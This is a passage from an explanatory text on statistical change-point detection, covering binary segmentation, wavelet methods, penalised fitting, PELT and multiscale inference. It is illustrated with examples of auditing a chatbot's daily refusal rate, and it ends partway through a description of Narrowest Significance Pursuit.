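Searching more stretches gives noise more chances to produce a high contrast. Testing every split of every stretch in a 120-day series takes about 288,000 comparisons, against 119 for the whole series alone. Treating them all as separate tests leads to a threshold of √(6 log T), or 5.4, which would usually miss the dip. *The Multiple Change-in-Gaussian-Mean Problem* (Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz, 2024) describes this threshold as too strict because the comparisons overlap so heavily. It reports that, in practice, √(2 log T) tends to find too many changes and √(3.38 log T), the source of the 4.0 above, too few. No one has found a constant that works well everywhere, and some methods choose the number of changes without a fixed threshold.

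**Wild binary segmentation** (WBS), which Fryzlewicz introduced in 2014, picks M stretches with random start and end dates. It computes every contrast within each stretch and takes the largest overall. If that contrast exceeds the threshold, WBS records its date, discards every stretch that contains the date, and repeats the search with the rest. Discarding these stretches prevents WBS from reporting the same change several times at slightly different dates.

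Fryzlewicz recommends 5,000 draws for series of up to a few thousand scores. The theoretical number needed grows with the square of T divided by the shortest segment, and is about 4,000 for the 120-day example. This number is very cautious, because the series has only 7,140 stretches of two days or more, and about 600 of them have an expected contrast above 4.0. Fifty random draws would miss all of these only about 1% of the time. A series this short does not need random draws, because a computer can check every stretch almost instantly. Random draws become useful for longer records, because an exhaustive search of a year of hourly tests would require more than 100 billion comparisons.

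The original paper claimed that WBS could find changes almost as close together as any method could. Kovács and colleagues dispute this because the proof applies results for a single change to stretches that may contain several. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz acknowledge in their 2024 account that the stretch with the largest contrast may include more than one change, in which case it may not be the best one for dating any of them. This seems to matter little in practice. In the simulations by Kovács and colleagues, choosing the largest contrast often worked at least as well as rules with stronger guarantees.

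WBS has a more serious problem when changes are frequent, because it can run out of stretches. *Detecting possibly frequent change-points* (Fryzlewicz, 2018) simulated a series of 1,000 scores whose level switched every five scores, making 199 changes. After drawing 5,000 stretches, WBS repeatedly discarded so many that it produced only 119 candidate dates, so no threshold could have recovered all the changes.

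**WBS2**, the recursive version from that paper, draws about 100 new stretches each time it cuts the series, so short pieces get as many draws as long ones. Once a piece is short enough, the program checks every stretch in it. It keeps cutting until it has ranked every date by contrast. *Multiple change point detection under serial dependence* (Cho and Fryzlewicz, 2022) proves that if the number of changes is fixed and each segment makes up at least a minimum share of the series, the top of this ranking contains a date close to every true change. The proof allows for some kinds of correlated noise and requires far fewer stretches than WBS does, 73 per step in the 120-day example. It does not show how far down the ranking the true changes extend.

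**Seeded intervals** replace the random draws with a fixed grid. In the version that halves the length at each layer, the grid for a 120-day series starts with the whole series. The second layer has three 60-day stretches (days 1 to 60, 31 to 90 and 61 to 120), the third has seven 30-day stretches, and so on down to the shortest lengths. The grid contains 247 stretches, most of them short. Two analysts with the same data will search the same stretches, which helps with an audit.

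The grid may miss the best stretch, though. Its strongest expected contrast for the dip comes from days 31 to 90, which contain 50 normal days and 10 of the 15 bad ones. That expected contrast is 4.1, just above the stricter threshold, so the observed contrast would pass about half the time. Kovács and colleagues recommend a finer grid, with each layer about 71% as long as the one before, but it gives no improvement in this example. Their guarantee concerns how the requirements grow for long series, and the grid can still line up poorly with the dip in a single series of 120 scores.

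**Narrowest-over-threshold** is a rule for choosing among random or seeded stretches. Baranowski, Chen and Fryzlewicz (2016), in *Narrowest-Over-Threshold Change-point Detection*, take the shortest stretch whose contrast exceeds the threshold, instead of the one with the largest contrast, because a short stretch is less likely to contain a second change. For the dip, with expected values and a threshold of 4.0, the rule would select days 63 to 95 for the start and days 81 to 113 for the recovery, both 33 days long.

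The rule is particularly useful when a score drifts instead of jumping. Baranowski and colleagues describe a series that rises until time 350, stays level until 650 and then falls. The best fit with a single bend puts it at 500, where the slope doesn't change, so a method that relies on long stretches will report a change at the wrong time. Short stretches around 350 or 650 avoid this error because each contains only one bend. With M random stretches, the rule takes about as much computation as WBS.

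Combined with seeded intervals, the rule also has the strongest guarantee of those discussed so far. Kovács and colleagues prove that it finds the right number of changes, with a probability that approaches 1 as the series grows, if the smallest squared shift times the length of the shortest segment exceeds a constant times σ² log T. Apart from the size of the constant, no method can succeed under a weaker condition. However, the result can be unstable. Two similar thresholds may select different stretches and so give different sets of dates, and raising the threshold can even increase the number of changes. *High-Dimensional Change Point Analysis for Temporally Dependent Data* (2026), for example, still combines random stretches with this rule, and applies the combination to many series at once.

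**Moving sums** are simpler than any of these. The analyst chooses a window length G and, for each date, compares the average of the G scores before it with the average of the G scores after it. If the difference exceeds a threshold on consecutive dates, the analyst counts that run as one change and places it at the date with the largest difference. The analyst also merges runs separated by only a small gap.

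The contrast depends on the window length. At day 80 in the example, the expected contrast is 2.6 with 7-day windows, 3.9 with 15-day windows and 2.7 with 30-day windows. The short windows contain too few scores, and the long ones mix the dip with the recovery. With 30-day windows, the expected contrast is the same for every date from day 65 to day 80, because the later window contains the whole dip for each of those dates. The peak therefore no longer identifies the start of the dip. Even the ideal 15-day window gives a lower contrast than the 5.0 available from days 1 to 95, because it uses only 15 of the 80 normal days before the dip.

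Under the basic guarantee for moving sums, the method finds the right number of changes and dates each to within G days as the series grows, provided the changes are more than 2G apart and large enough to stand out from the noise in windows of that length. According to the review *Data segmentation algorithms* (2020), moving sums locate multiple changes better than binary segmentation but have less power as a test for whether any change occurred. Using several window lengths partly overcomes the problem but produces duplicate detections. Cho and Kirch (2020), in *Two-stage data segmentation permitting multiscale change points, heavy tails and dependence*, remove the duplicates by checking whether each candidate improves the fit enough to justify keeping it. Their method can find brief large shifts and long small ones in the same series, and its computing time grows only as T log T.

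### Limits on detection and dating

Some changes are too small or too brief for any method. For a temporary dip of depth d that lasts m days in a series of T, Cho and Kirch cite a limit of roughly

d√m / σ = √(2 log(T/m)).

If a dip falls below this threshold by a margin that grows with the length of the series, a very long record with the dip looks the same as one without it. The left side of the formula is the strength of the evidence when the analyst knows exactly which days to check and what the normal level is. On the right, T/m is the number of separate places where a dip of that length could be, and √(2 log(T/m)) is roughly the highest value that noise alone would produce in that many places.

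For the 120-day example, the left side is 1.41 × √15, or 5.5, and the right side is 2.0. The dip is well above the limit, so when binary segmentation misses it, the cause is the method rather than a lack of evidence. But the limit applies to very long series, so a dip just above it in a 120-day record could still easily be missed.

Changes that only just pass a threshold also look larger than they are, because noise in the right direction helped them to pass. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz simulated 100 scores with a shift of half a standard deviation in the middle. The test detected the shift about half the time, and the estimated size was on average 62% too large. With 400 scores, the test detected it over 97% of the time, and the estimate was on average 7.4% too large. A tester who only just detects a fall in refusals should therefore estimate its size again from new scores, if the change is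 still in effect.

To see how accurate the estimated date is, suppose that the levels before and after the change are known and the analyst is comparing the true date with one m days later. The choice affects only whether the m scores in between are assigned to the old level or the new one. The later date fits better if noise moves the average of those scores more than halfway from the new level to the old one. For the start of the dip, half the shift is 1.5 points and the noise in one day's score is 2.12 points, so a date one day late fits better than the true one 24% of the time. The probability falls to 6% for a date five days late and 1% for one ten days late.

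Scores from months earlier affect this comparison only by making the estimates of the two levels more precise. A longer record therefore makes a change easier to detect but hardly any easier to date. The typical dating error is proportional to σ²/Δ², so halving the shift Δ roughly quadruples the error. If a series contains many changes, the largest dating error is greater by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of changes. According to Cho and Kirch, no method can avoid this.

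The first and last of Anthropic's infrastructure changes in late August 2025 were four days apart. If a change shifted a daily score by 1.41 standard deviations, a date four days late would fit better than the true one about 8% of the time. With a shift half that size, the chance rises to 24%, and another year of earlier scores would barely change it. Testing more prompts each day would help if most of the noise comes from sampling, because it would reduce the standard deviation of the scores around the change.

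## Wavelet methods

A wavelet transform turns a series of scores into one overall average and a set of differences between the averages of neighbouring stretches, with stretches of several lengths. A transform of T scores produces only T − 1 differences, which together with the overall average are enough to rebuild the series exactly. Wild binary segmentation, by comparison, may compute millions of overlapping contrasts.

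### The Haar transform

The simplest version, the Haar transform, takes the scores in pairs and records each pair's average and difference. It then treats the averages as a new, shorter series and repeats the process until only one average is left. The number of scores has to be a power of two, such as 8 or 128. Multiplying the difference between two averages of m scores each by √(m/2) gives a *coefficient*. If the scores have independent noise of standard deviation σ, every coefficient also has noise of standard deviation σ.

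If the scores are constant across a stretch, its two averages are equal and its coefficient is zero. A shift in level changes only the coefficients whose stretches contain it. Stretches of the same length do not overlap, so the shift changes at most one coefficient per length, or 10 of the 1,023 coefficients for a series of 1,024 scores. Noise affects all 1,023 equally. An analyst can therefore set the small coefficients to zero, which removes most of the noise and little of the shift, and then run the transform backwards to estimate the levels.

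Suppose a service's daily refusal rate, in percent and leaving out noise, is 90, 90, 90, 86, 86, 86, 86, 86.

| Days compared | Averages | Size of coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 and 5–8 | 89 and 86 | 4.24 |
| 1–2 and 3–4 | 90 and 88 | 2.00 |
| 5–6 and 7–8 | 86 and 86 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 90 and 86 | 2.83 |
| The other three pairs of days | Equal | 0 |

The usual threshold is σ√(2 log T), which is 4.08 for eight scores with noise of 2. Only the first coefficient exceeds it. Inverting the transform then gives 89% for days 1 to 4 and 86% for days 5 to 8, which places the change one day late. The shift does not fall on a halving point, so the transform needs three coefficients to describe it, and the threshold removes two of them.

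Keeping more coefficients can make the estimate worse. Noise would lift the coefficient for days 3 and 4 above the threshold about 27% of the time. If it were kept along with the largest one, the estimated levels would be 89, 89, 91, 87 and then 86, with three changes instead of one.

### Steps that can fall anywhere

An unbalanced Haar step can split a stretch at any point. With a scores before the split and b after it, each earlier score gets the weight √(1/a − 1/(a + b)) and each later score gets −√(1/b − 1/(a + b)). The weights add up to zero and their squares add up to one. Multiplying the scores by these weights and adding the results gives

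√[ab/(a + b)] × (average before − average after).

This is the contrast that binary segmentation uses to compare averages. For a split after the third day it equals √(15/8) × 4, or 5.48, which is above the threshold and gives the right date. The squares of the three ordinary coefficients add up to 30, which is also the square of 5.48, so the unbalanced step puts into one coefficient what the ordinary transform spreads over three.

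*Unbalanced Haar technique for nonparametric function estimation* (Fryzlewicz, 2007) describes a method that chooses the splits from the data. It cuts the series where the contrast is largest, then repeats the search in each piece until only single scores remain. It applies the threshold afterwards. Binary segmentation chooses its cuts the same way but stops searching a piece once no contrast in it is large enough.

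The difference matters for the 120-day series in which refusals fell from 90% to 87% on days 81 to 95. Binary segmentation typically stops at the first step. The unbalanced Haar method cuts at day 80 even though the expected contrast there, 2.7, is below the threshold of 3.1. It then finds the recovery at day 95, where the expected contrast is 4.3. After thresholding, the estimated levels are 89.6%, 87.8% and 90.8%. The threshold removed the coefficient for day 80, so these levels are wrong even though the dates are right.

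Fryzlewicz tested the method on 1,000 noisy copies of a series with 2,048 values and 11 jumps. It found exactly 11 jumps in 461 copies. The ordinary Haar transform never found exactly 11, and usually reported between 21 and 25. The accompanying theorem shows that the average squared error of the estimated levels shrinks roughly as log²T/T when the number of jumps is fixed, but it does not guarantee the correct number of jumps. Splits chosen to fit the data also fit some of the noise, so more false changes pass the threshold than would with splits fixed in advance.

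### Merging from the bottom up

The 2007 method and binary segmentation both begin with the whole record. Fryzlewicz (2018), in *Tail-greedy bottom-up data decompositions and fast multiple change-point detection*, reverses the order. The method starts from single scores and joins the neighbours that differ least:

1. Treat every score as a separate stretch.
2. Compute the contrast between each pair of neighbouring stretches.
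3. Merge the pairs with the smallest contrasts, ignoring sign. The default number of merges in one pass is 1% of the stretches that remain, rounded up, and no stretch may take part in two merges in the same pass.
4. Record the contrast for each merge, and go back to step 2 until one stretch is left.

In the eight-day example without noise, the first six merges each have a contrast of zero and leave two stretches, days 1 to 3 and days 4 to 8. The final merge, which joins them, has a contrast of 5.48.

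The arithmetic is light. For each stretch of n scores the program stores one number, s, which is the sum of the scores divided by √n. When it merges stretches with n₁ and n₂ scores, it computes

contrast = √[n₂/(n₁ + n₂)] × s₁ − √[n₁/(n₁ + n₂)] × s₂

new s = √[n₁/(n₁ + n₂)] × s₁ + √[n₂/(n₁ + n₂)] × s₂.

The squares of the two results sum to s₁² + s₂², so a merge never loses the series' variation. Early merges account for very little of it because their contrasts are small. Most of the variation therefore ends up in a few late merges between long stretches, where real changes should stand out.

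"Tail-greedy" means taking several of the smallest contrasts in each pass. An earlier version in the 2007 paper merged one pair at a time, which took on the order of T² operations, and it had no guarantee of accuracy. The newer version takes at most about T log²T operations. Fryzlewicz ran it on 100,000 values in about six seconds on a 2015 desktop computer.

The early merges are also the weak point because, as Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz note, comparing one score with one other has very little power. A small difference between two days' scores therefore does not show that nothing changed between them. With a shift of four points and noise of 2, the two scores on either side of the change will be closer together than a given pair from elsewhere in the series about 27% of the time. The program cannot undo a merge across a real change, so the estimated date moves to the edge of the merged stretch.

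The thresholding also differs from that of the 2007 method. A merge is kept if its contrast, or the contrast of any earlier merge inside it, exceeds the threshold. In the 120-day example, the ideal sequence of merges ends by joining the dip to the days after it (contrast 4.3) and then joining both to the first 80 days (contrast 2.7). The last merge is kept only because the contrast of the one before it exceeds the threshold, and the estimated levels are 90%, 87% and 90%.

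The strongest theorem assumes independent, normally distributed noise, a fixed number of changes and a minimum shift size. If the shortest segment grows faster than log²T, the method finds the right number of changes with probability approaching 1 and dates each to within a multiple of log²T. Binary segmentation needs much longer segments.

But the theorem covers a more cautious procedure than the one most users will run. It uses a threshold up to 41% higher than the default and two clean-up stages that recheck the surviving changes. In simulations, Fryzlewicz found that the first stage rarely made a difference and that the second often removed real changes, so the recommended settings leave both out. Without them, the theory allows the number of reported changes to exceed the true number by a factor that grows with log T. The higher threshold would be about 4.4 for 120 scores, just above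 the 4.3 expected for the dip.

Tail-greedy merging performs well in simulations with its default settings, especially when changes are frequent. On the 1,000-value series with 199 changes, where wild binary segmentation ran out of stretches, it found exactly the right number of changes in 68 of 100 simulations. On the 2,048-value series with 11 jumps, it was right 44 times, binary segmentation 45 times, and wild binary segmentation 33 or 42 times, depending on how it chose the number of changes. Wild binary segmentation estimated the levels more accurately, with an average squared error of about 2.5, against 3.2 for tail-greedy merging. Tail-greedy merging therefore has no clear advantage for a service with a few lasting updates. It suits a service that switches back and forth every few days, perhaps because its provider keeps moving traffic between two configurations.

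Testers often have many series, such as separate refusal rates for weapons, fraud and self-harm requests. *High-dimensional sparsity-adaptive multiple change-point detection* (2026) applies each merge to all the series at once, so each merge yields a contrast for every series. *Multiple change-point detection via bottom-up scanning* (2026) looks for broader changes in distribution as well as shifts in the average. In one simulation, 500 series of 400 values had five changes only 15 steps apart, and the method detected all five at high rates.

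### What wavelets offer when errors are correlated

Errors that carry over from day to day largely cancel when an analyst subtracts one day's score from the next, but not when the analyst subtracts one long average from another. The table shows the effect on ordinary Haar coefficients for 128 daily scores, assuming each error keeps half of the previous one (φ = 0.5) and a single score has a variance of 1.

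| Scores on each side | Number of coefficients | Noise variance | Threshold for this length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 0.50 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 32 | 0.94 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.62 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 8 | 2.25 | 4.7 |
| 16 | 4 | 2.63 | 5.0 |
| 32 | 2 | 2.81 | 5.2 |
| 64 | 1 | 2.91 | 5.3 |

The transform reduces the correlation between neighbouring values, which statisticians call *whitening*. Neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.5, but neighbouring coefficients of the same length have a correlation of at most 0.17 in absolute value. The remaining effect of the correlation is mostly that the noise level differs by length, so the analyst can set a separate threshold for each length. A single threshold of 3.1, which suits independent errors, would be too strict for one-day differences and far too lenient for long ones. A coefficient with 32 scores on each side would exceed it by chance 6% of the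 time, compared with 0.2% if the errors were independent.

The default noise estimate in the 2007 method makes this worse because it uses differences between neighbouring scores. With φ = 0.5, the estimate would be about 0.7 instead of 1, and the program would apply a threshold of 2.2 at every length, which is less than half the threshold needed for the longest comparisons.

Whitening helps least with lasting shifts, which appear mainly in the long comparisons. There the noise variance approaches the long-run variance, 3 in this case, and the analyst has to estimate it from very few coefficients. Only seven of the 127 have 16 or more scores on each side, and a real shift may have inflated some of those. There are many short comparisons, but the analyst can use them to estimate the long-run variance only by assuming a statistical model that links the two. If a condition such as an unusual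 server load lasts two months, no threshold can distinguish it from a two-month change in the AI model. The table also does not apply directly to unbalanced steps, which have different numbers of scores on each side and positions chosen from the data.

In a supplement to the tail-greedy paper, Fryzlewicz (2017) adapts merging to correlated errors that need not be normal. His version rearranges the tree of merges and discards every contrast with fewer than a multiple of log T scores on either side, because averages of so few scores may be far from normally distributed. It still uses a threshold proportional to √(log T). The proof requires errors more than a fixed number of steps apart to be independent. For non-normal errors whose correlation fades without ever reaching zero, the available theory requires a threshold that grows faster than √(log T). The proof also doesn't specify the constants,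 so a tester still has to choose the threshold for a particular series.

Results can depend heavily on how the analyst treats correlation, as an example in the main paper shows. Fryzlewicz analysed monthly changes in house prices in three London boroughs from 1995 to 2015. On the raw figures, the method found several shifts after the financial crisis, including a period from 2011 to 2013 when prices in Newham fell on average. After a time-series model had removed the correlation and changes in volatility, the same method found almost no shifts in those years. It now showed a marked drop during the crisis in Hackney and Tower Hamlets but not in Newham. Fryzlewicz does not recommend either analysis over the other, since the choice depends on what the analyst wants to know. An auditor of a chatbot would face the same choice if a run of low refusal rates could reflect either a temporary server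 condition or a change in the model.

### Changes in variability around a steady average

A service can change while its average score stays the same. Suppose a provider starts sending each day's test at random to one of two groups of servers, one where the model refuses 88% of harmful requests and one where it refuses 92%. With 500 prompts a day, the average stays at 90%, but the standard deviation of the daily score rises from 1.3 to 2.4 points. The expected difference between the average scores before and after any date is still zero.

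Cho and Fryzlewicz (2012), in *Multiscale and multilevel technique for consistent segmentation of nonstationary time series*, detect such changes by squaring wavelet coefficients. They compute the coefficients at every starting date, so the comparisons do not depend on halving points. The squared coefficients for each length form a *wavelet periodogram*, whose average level depends on the variance and serial correlation of the scores. A change in either therefore shifts the average level of at least one periodogram. In the example with two server groups, the squared one-day differences would roughly triple on average.

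The pattern across lengths can also help identify the kind of change. If φ rose from 0 to 0.5 while the variance of the scores stayed at 1, the average squared coefficient would fall from 1 to 0.50 for one-day comparisons and rise from 1 to 1.62 for four-day ones. A tester might see this if the provider switched from sending each request to a random server to using "sticky" routing.

The method runs binary segmentation on each periodogram separately. Squared values vary more when their average is higher, so the method divides each contrast by the local average before comparing it with a threshold. Cho and Fryzlewicz set the threshold for each comparison length by simulating series without changes. The constant in the threshold more than doubles from the shortest length to the fourth, because longer comparisons overlap more, which makes their squares more strongly correlated. The method then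 rechecks each break using only the data between the neighbouring breaks. When several periodograms have breaks close together, it counts them as one and keeps the date from the shortest comparisons, which is usually the most accurate.

Very long wavelets are of little use here because their squared coefficients are highly correlated and they blur each change over a period as long as the wavelet. For a series of 1,024 values, the program starts with the three shortest wavelet lengths and adds longer ones only if they reveal further changes.

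In one set of simulations, the correlation between neighbouring values went from 0.4 to −0.6 and then to 0.5, and the method found exactly two breaks in 96 of 100 series. In another set, each value was almost equal to the previous one plus noise whose standard deviation rose from 1 to 1.5 and later fell back. The method found exactly two breaks in 97 series, while Auto-PARM, a competing method, did so in 16. On daily values of the Dow Jones share index from January 2007 to January 2009, the method placed breaks in late July 2007, when the credit crisis began, and in mid-September 2008, when the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed.

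The simulations used series of 1,024 values, which would take nearly three years to collect with daily tests or six weeks with hourly ones. Squares are much noisier than the scores themselves. The square of a normally distributed error has a standard deviation 1.4 times its mean. The consistency proof requires segments longer than a constant times T^(7/8), where T is the length of the series. For 1,024 values, T^(7/8) is about 430, but the constant is unknown. The simulations suggest that shorter segments are enough when the change is large. With a first segment of 50 values, the method found exactly one break in 97 of 100 series.

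### Jumps on top of a smooth drift

The methods described so far for detecting shifts in the average all assume that the level is constant between changes. Suppose instead that a refusal rate falls by 0.02 percentage points a day for 128 days, with independent daily noise that has a standard deviation of one point. The averages of the two halves differ by 1.28 points, which gives a Haar coefficient of 7.2. The threshold is 3.1, so the analyst would report a step in the middle of the series, even though the underlying rate fell no faster there than on any other day. The coefficient would be 2.8 times as large over twice as many days.

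*Multiscale Jump Testing and Estimation Under Complex Temporal Dynamics* (Wu and Zhou, 2019) replaces the Haar step with a smooth filter that ignores straight slopes. The filter's weights have the same signs as the Haar step's near the candidate date, but some farther away have the opposite sign. In effect, the filter extends the trend on each side up to the candidate date and measures the gap between the two, which is zero for a steady decline but not for a sudden drop.

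For each date, the test applies the filter over windows of many lengths, divides each result by an estimate of the local noise, and keeps the largest. The noise may be correlated, and its variance and correlation may change over time. The analyst chooses a false alarm rate, and a formula gives the threshold for it. If a long series contains no jumps, the probability of reporting any is close to that rate. Wu and Zhou recommend the formula for series of at least 500 values and simulate the threshold for shorter ones. A final step compares averages near each detected jump to estimate its date more accurately.

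In simulations with 500 values, a curved trend, two jumps and five types of noise, the jump test found exactly two jumps in 97% to nearly 100% of runs. The jumps were large, at 2.75 against a noise standard deviation of roughly 1. Wild binary segmentation and three other methods designed for constant levels tended to report many false changes on such trends. Some of them also reported false changes when there was no trend but the noise was correlated. On a series with one jump, constant levels on either side and correlated noise, wild binary segmentation found the right number of jumps in 19% of runs and reported an average of 5.6, while the jump test found the right number in every run.

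Ignoring slopes makes the filter much less sensitive. Over windows of the same length, the recommended filter has a signal-to-noise ratio 0.446 times that of a Haar step, so it needs about five times as many scores to detect the same jump. For a refusal rate measured with 200 prompts a day, a three-point fall is 1.41 standard deviations. In a 500-day series with a 5% false alarm rate, the filter would need about 70 days on each side of the fall for an even chance of detecting it. For a series of this length, Wu and Zhou use windows of up to 83 scores on each side, and their theory requires jumps to be at least twice that far apart. A two-week fault in a daily series is therefore too brief for this test. With hourly scores, the minimum distance between jumps is about a week.

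The test is designed to detect jumps, such as those caused by a sudden update, so it also misses gradual change. It would not flag a refusal rate that slid from 95% to 85% over a year, even though users would probably care more about the drop than about how it happened. To handle such trends, *Detecting linear trend changes in data sequences* (2019) extends tail-greedy merging to straight lines. Its wavelets give zero on any straight stretch, so the method can date the point where a slope begins or changes, such as the start of a slow decline in evaluation scores. It can also pick out single unusual scores.

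## Deciding how many changes are real

Adding a change point to a fit never makes the fit worse. Even if a service did not change, splitting its scores at a date picked in advance lowers the squared error by one noise variance on average, because the average on each side fits the noise there. Splitting at the best of 119 possible dates lowers it by more. As Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz point out, a fit with a change point after every score has no error because it repeats the data. A search for change points therefore needs a rule for when to stop adding them.

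Different rules can give very different answers. *tidychangepoint* (Baumer and Suárez Sierra, 2025) analysed yearly temperatures in central England since 1659. Wild binary segmentation found two changes, in 1701 and 1988, under one stopping rule, and five under the default settings of the paper's software. Another method, PELT, also found five, but none in the same years, partly because it looked for changes in variance as well as in the average.

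### A cost for every change

Penalised fitting charges a fixed cost β for each change and chooses the number and dates that minimise

(squared error around the segment averages) / σ² + β × (number of changes).

The best-known choice is the Schwarz criterion, also called the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). When the noise level σ is known, β is 2 log T, which is 9.6 for a series of 120 scores. One split lowers the first term by the square of its contrast, so the contrast of a single change has to reach 3.1, the same threshold as in binary segmentation. With a penalty, however, several changes can also be evaluated together, rather than one split at a time as in binary segmentation.

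This matters for the 120-day series in which the refusal rate dips from 90% to 87% on days 81 to 95. The improvements below are calculated without noise.

| Fit | Improvement | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One change, after day 80 | 7.5 | 9.6 | Rejected |
| Two changes, after days 80 and 95 | 26.3 | 19.1 | Accepted |

A search that adds one change at a time tests day 80 and stops because the improvement is smaller than the penalty for adding a change. It never tests the second change, which would have added 18.8 to the improvement, almost twice its penalty. With noise included, the improvement at the two true dates exceeds 19.1 about 80% of the time.

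Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz describe a proof from 1988 that the Schwarz criterion finds the right number of changes with probability approaching 1 as the series grows. The proof requires a fixed number of changes of fixed size, with segments that lengthen in proportion to the series. A penalty of 2 log T is practically the smallest for which the proof works. Higher penalties also work, but they make real changes harder to detect. The next table shows the results of applying several penalties to the dip.

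| Penalty | Cost of two changes | Chance that the dip covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Akaike criterion, 4 per change | 8.0 | 99% |
| log T per change | 9.6 | 98% |
| Schwarz criterion, 2 log T per change | 19.1 | 80% |
| Modified BIC, which depends on spacing | 24.7 | 60% |
| 3.38 log T per change | 32.4 | 32% |

The small penalties find the dip almost every time, but they also mistake a lot of noise for changes. Under the Akaike criterion, a split needs a contrast of only 2. A date fixed in advance would reach that by chance about 5% of the time, and there are 119 dates to choose from. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz report that the criterion often finds far too many changes.

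Some authors also call the version in the second row BIC, which can confuse anyone comparing audits. Baumer and Suárez Sierra's definition counts the new level, but not the date, as a parameter estimated from the data, which halves the penalty to log T per change. The misleading fit with one change after day 80 would then pass, since 7.5 exceeds 4.8. An audit should therefore state the penalty as a number.

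The last row uses the constant behind the stricter threshold of 4.0 for wild binary segmentation. On expected values, that method would accept both ends of the dip, whose contrasts are 5.0 and 4.3, but the same constant used as a penalty rejects the pair. The results differ because wild binary segmentation tests each end separately and so counts the 15 low days as evidence twice, while the penalty counts them once.

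The result also depends on how much history the analyst includes. In a five-year daily record with the same dip and no other change, adding two changes would improve the fit by 29.8 but incur a penalty of 30.0. The chance of accepting the dip would fall from 80% to about 50%.

### Finding the cheapest fit

A series of 120 scores has 2^119 possible sets of change points, more than 10^35, so a program cannot try them all. It does not need to, because the best fit to the first t scores consists of a last segment and the best fit to everything before it. Let F(t) be the lowest total for the first t scores, and let C(s, t) be the squared error, divided by σ², when days s + 1 to t share one level. Then

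F(t) = the smallest value of F(s) + C(s, t) + β over all s < t,

starting from F(0) = −β so that the first segment is free. Working from t = 1 to 120 takes 7,260 comparisons and gives the exact minimum.

PELT, short for "pruned exact linear time", speeds this up. Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley introduced it in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (2011). The program permanently drops a date s as soon as

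F(s) + C(s, t) ≥ F(t).

This is safe because, for any later day u, one level from s to u fits no better than separate levels from s to t and from t to u, so C(s, u) is at least C(s, t) + C(t, u). F(s) + C(s, u) is therefore at least F(t) + C(t, u), and putting the last change at t is at least as good as putting it at s. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) gives the rule for other measures of fit, which may need a constant added to its left side.

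The time this saves depends on the data. As long as the program has found no change, splitting the record at s lowers the squared error, so F(s) + C(s, t) stays below F(t) and the program can't discard any dates. Once there is a clear change, fitting one level across it adds a lot of squared error, and the program can discard the dates before it. PELT's running time therefore grows in proportion to T only if changes keep occurring as the record grows, and can otherwise grow with T². Even then, a year of hourly scores needs at most 38 million comparisons, which a laptop can handle.

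A penalty can also remove duplicates from the results of a different search. Moving sums with several window lengths produce duplicate candidates, and Cho and Kirch remove them by using the Schwarz criterion to compare every combination of neighbouring candidates. Candidates at days 78, 80 and 95 would give eight combinations. The pair 80 and 95 should usually score best, because day 78 adds almost nothing to the fit once day 80 is included. This two-stage method evaluates the start and end of a dip together, as PELT does, and the analyst does not have to set a maximum number of changes. Its theory covers noise with occasional extreme values, but the penalty per change then has to grow much faster than log T, because a few extreme scores can look like a brief change.

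### The fewest changes that leave only noise

A penalty of 9.6 does not tell an auditor how likely a false alarm is. Frick, Munk and Sieling (2013), in *Multiscale Change-Point Inference*, start from the error rate instead. Their method, SMUCE, looks for the smallest number of changes that leaves no stretch of scores too far from its fitted level. For every stretch of m scores within a segment, it computes

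|sum of (score − fitted level)| / (σ√m) − √(2 log(eT/m)), where e ≈ 2.718.

The first term is the number of standard errors between the stretch's average and the fitted level. The second is an allowance that is larger for short stretches, because there are more of them and an extreme value is therefore more likely. In a 120-day series, this allowance is 3.4 for a single day, 2.5 for 15 days and 1.4 for the whole series. A fit passes if the result is at most q for every stretch. If several fits with the smallest number of changes pass, SMUCE picks the one with the least squared error.

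The analyst simulates pure noise and sets q so that the largest result exceeds it with probability α, say 10%. The true levels then pass the test with probability at least 90%. When they pass, the simplest passing fit cannot have more changes than they do, so the chance of reporting too many changes is at most 10%. The chance of reporting at least three too many is at most 1%.

SMUCE has no such protection against reporting too few changes. Frick and colleagues prove a bound on that error, but it depends on the smallest shift and the shortest segment, which an auditor does not know. For the 120-day dip without noise, a fit with a single change near day 86 exceeds the allowance by only about 0.1. At α = 10%, q is at least 0.2, so SMUCE would accept that fit and report one change or none. One change would look like a small lasting fall instead of a dip.

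*FDR-Control in Multiscale Change-point Segmentation* (Li, Munk and Sieling, 2014) relaxes the guarantee. Its method, FDRSeg, applies a similar test to each segment separately, with a threshold suited to the segment's length. It controls the false discovery rate, defined as the expected value of (false changes)/(reported changes + 1). If each segment's test has error rate α, the false discovery rate is at most 2α/(1 − α), so setting α to about 4.8% limits it to about 10%.

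On a standard test series with 11 changes, SMUCE found six with α = 10%, while FDRSeg found all 11 with a false discovery limit of 10%. The gap widens as changes become more frequent, since SMUCE requires all true segments to pass at once. For a series with 50 changes, Li and colleagues calculate that SMUCE would need an α of about 99.5% to match FDRSeg's power at α = 10%, which would make its guarantee meaningless. On series with no changes, the two methods behaved almost identically.

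FDRSeg's guarantee depends on a generous definition of a true discovery. A reported change counts as true if a real one lies nearer to it than to the neighbouring reported changes or the ends of the series. For example, a single change reported at day 30 of a 120-day series counts as true if a real change came anywhere from day 15 to day 74. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is mainly about the number of changes, and they prove the accuracy of the dates separately.

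*Multiscale Quantile Regression with Local Error Control* (Liu and Li, 2024) extends the approach to medians and other quantiles, assuming only that the noise is independent. It lowers the bound from 2α/(1 − α) to α, but this bound limits how far the number of reported changes exceeds the true number, as a share of those reported, so one false change and one missed change would cancel out.

Their method, MUSCLE, is also less sensitive to how much of the record is analysed. Liu and Li ran it and six other methods on a simulated series of 400 scores, then on only the first 80. MUSCLE gave the same estimate for those 80 scores both times, while the other six methods gave different ones. Auditors would want this consistency because a finding about March should not disappear when December's scores are added.

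### Intervals that contain a change

Fryzlewicz (2020), in *Narrowest Significance Pursuit*, gives up exact dates in return for a stronger guarantee. His method returns a set of intervals, and with a chosen probability, such as 90%, every one of them contains at least one change. It works as follows:

1. Draw many intervals from the series, at random or from a grid.
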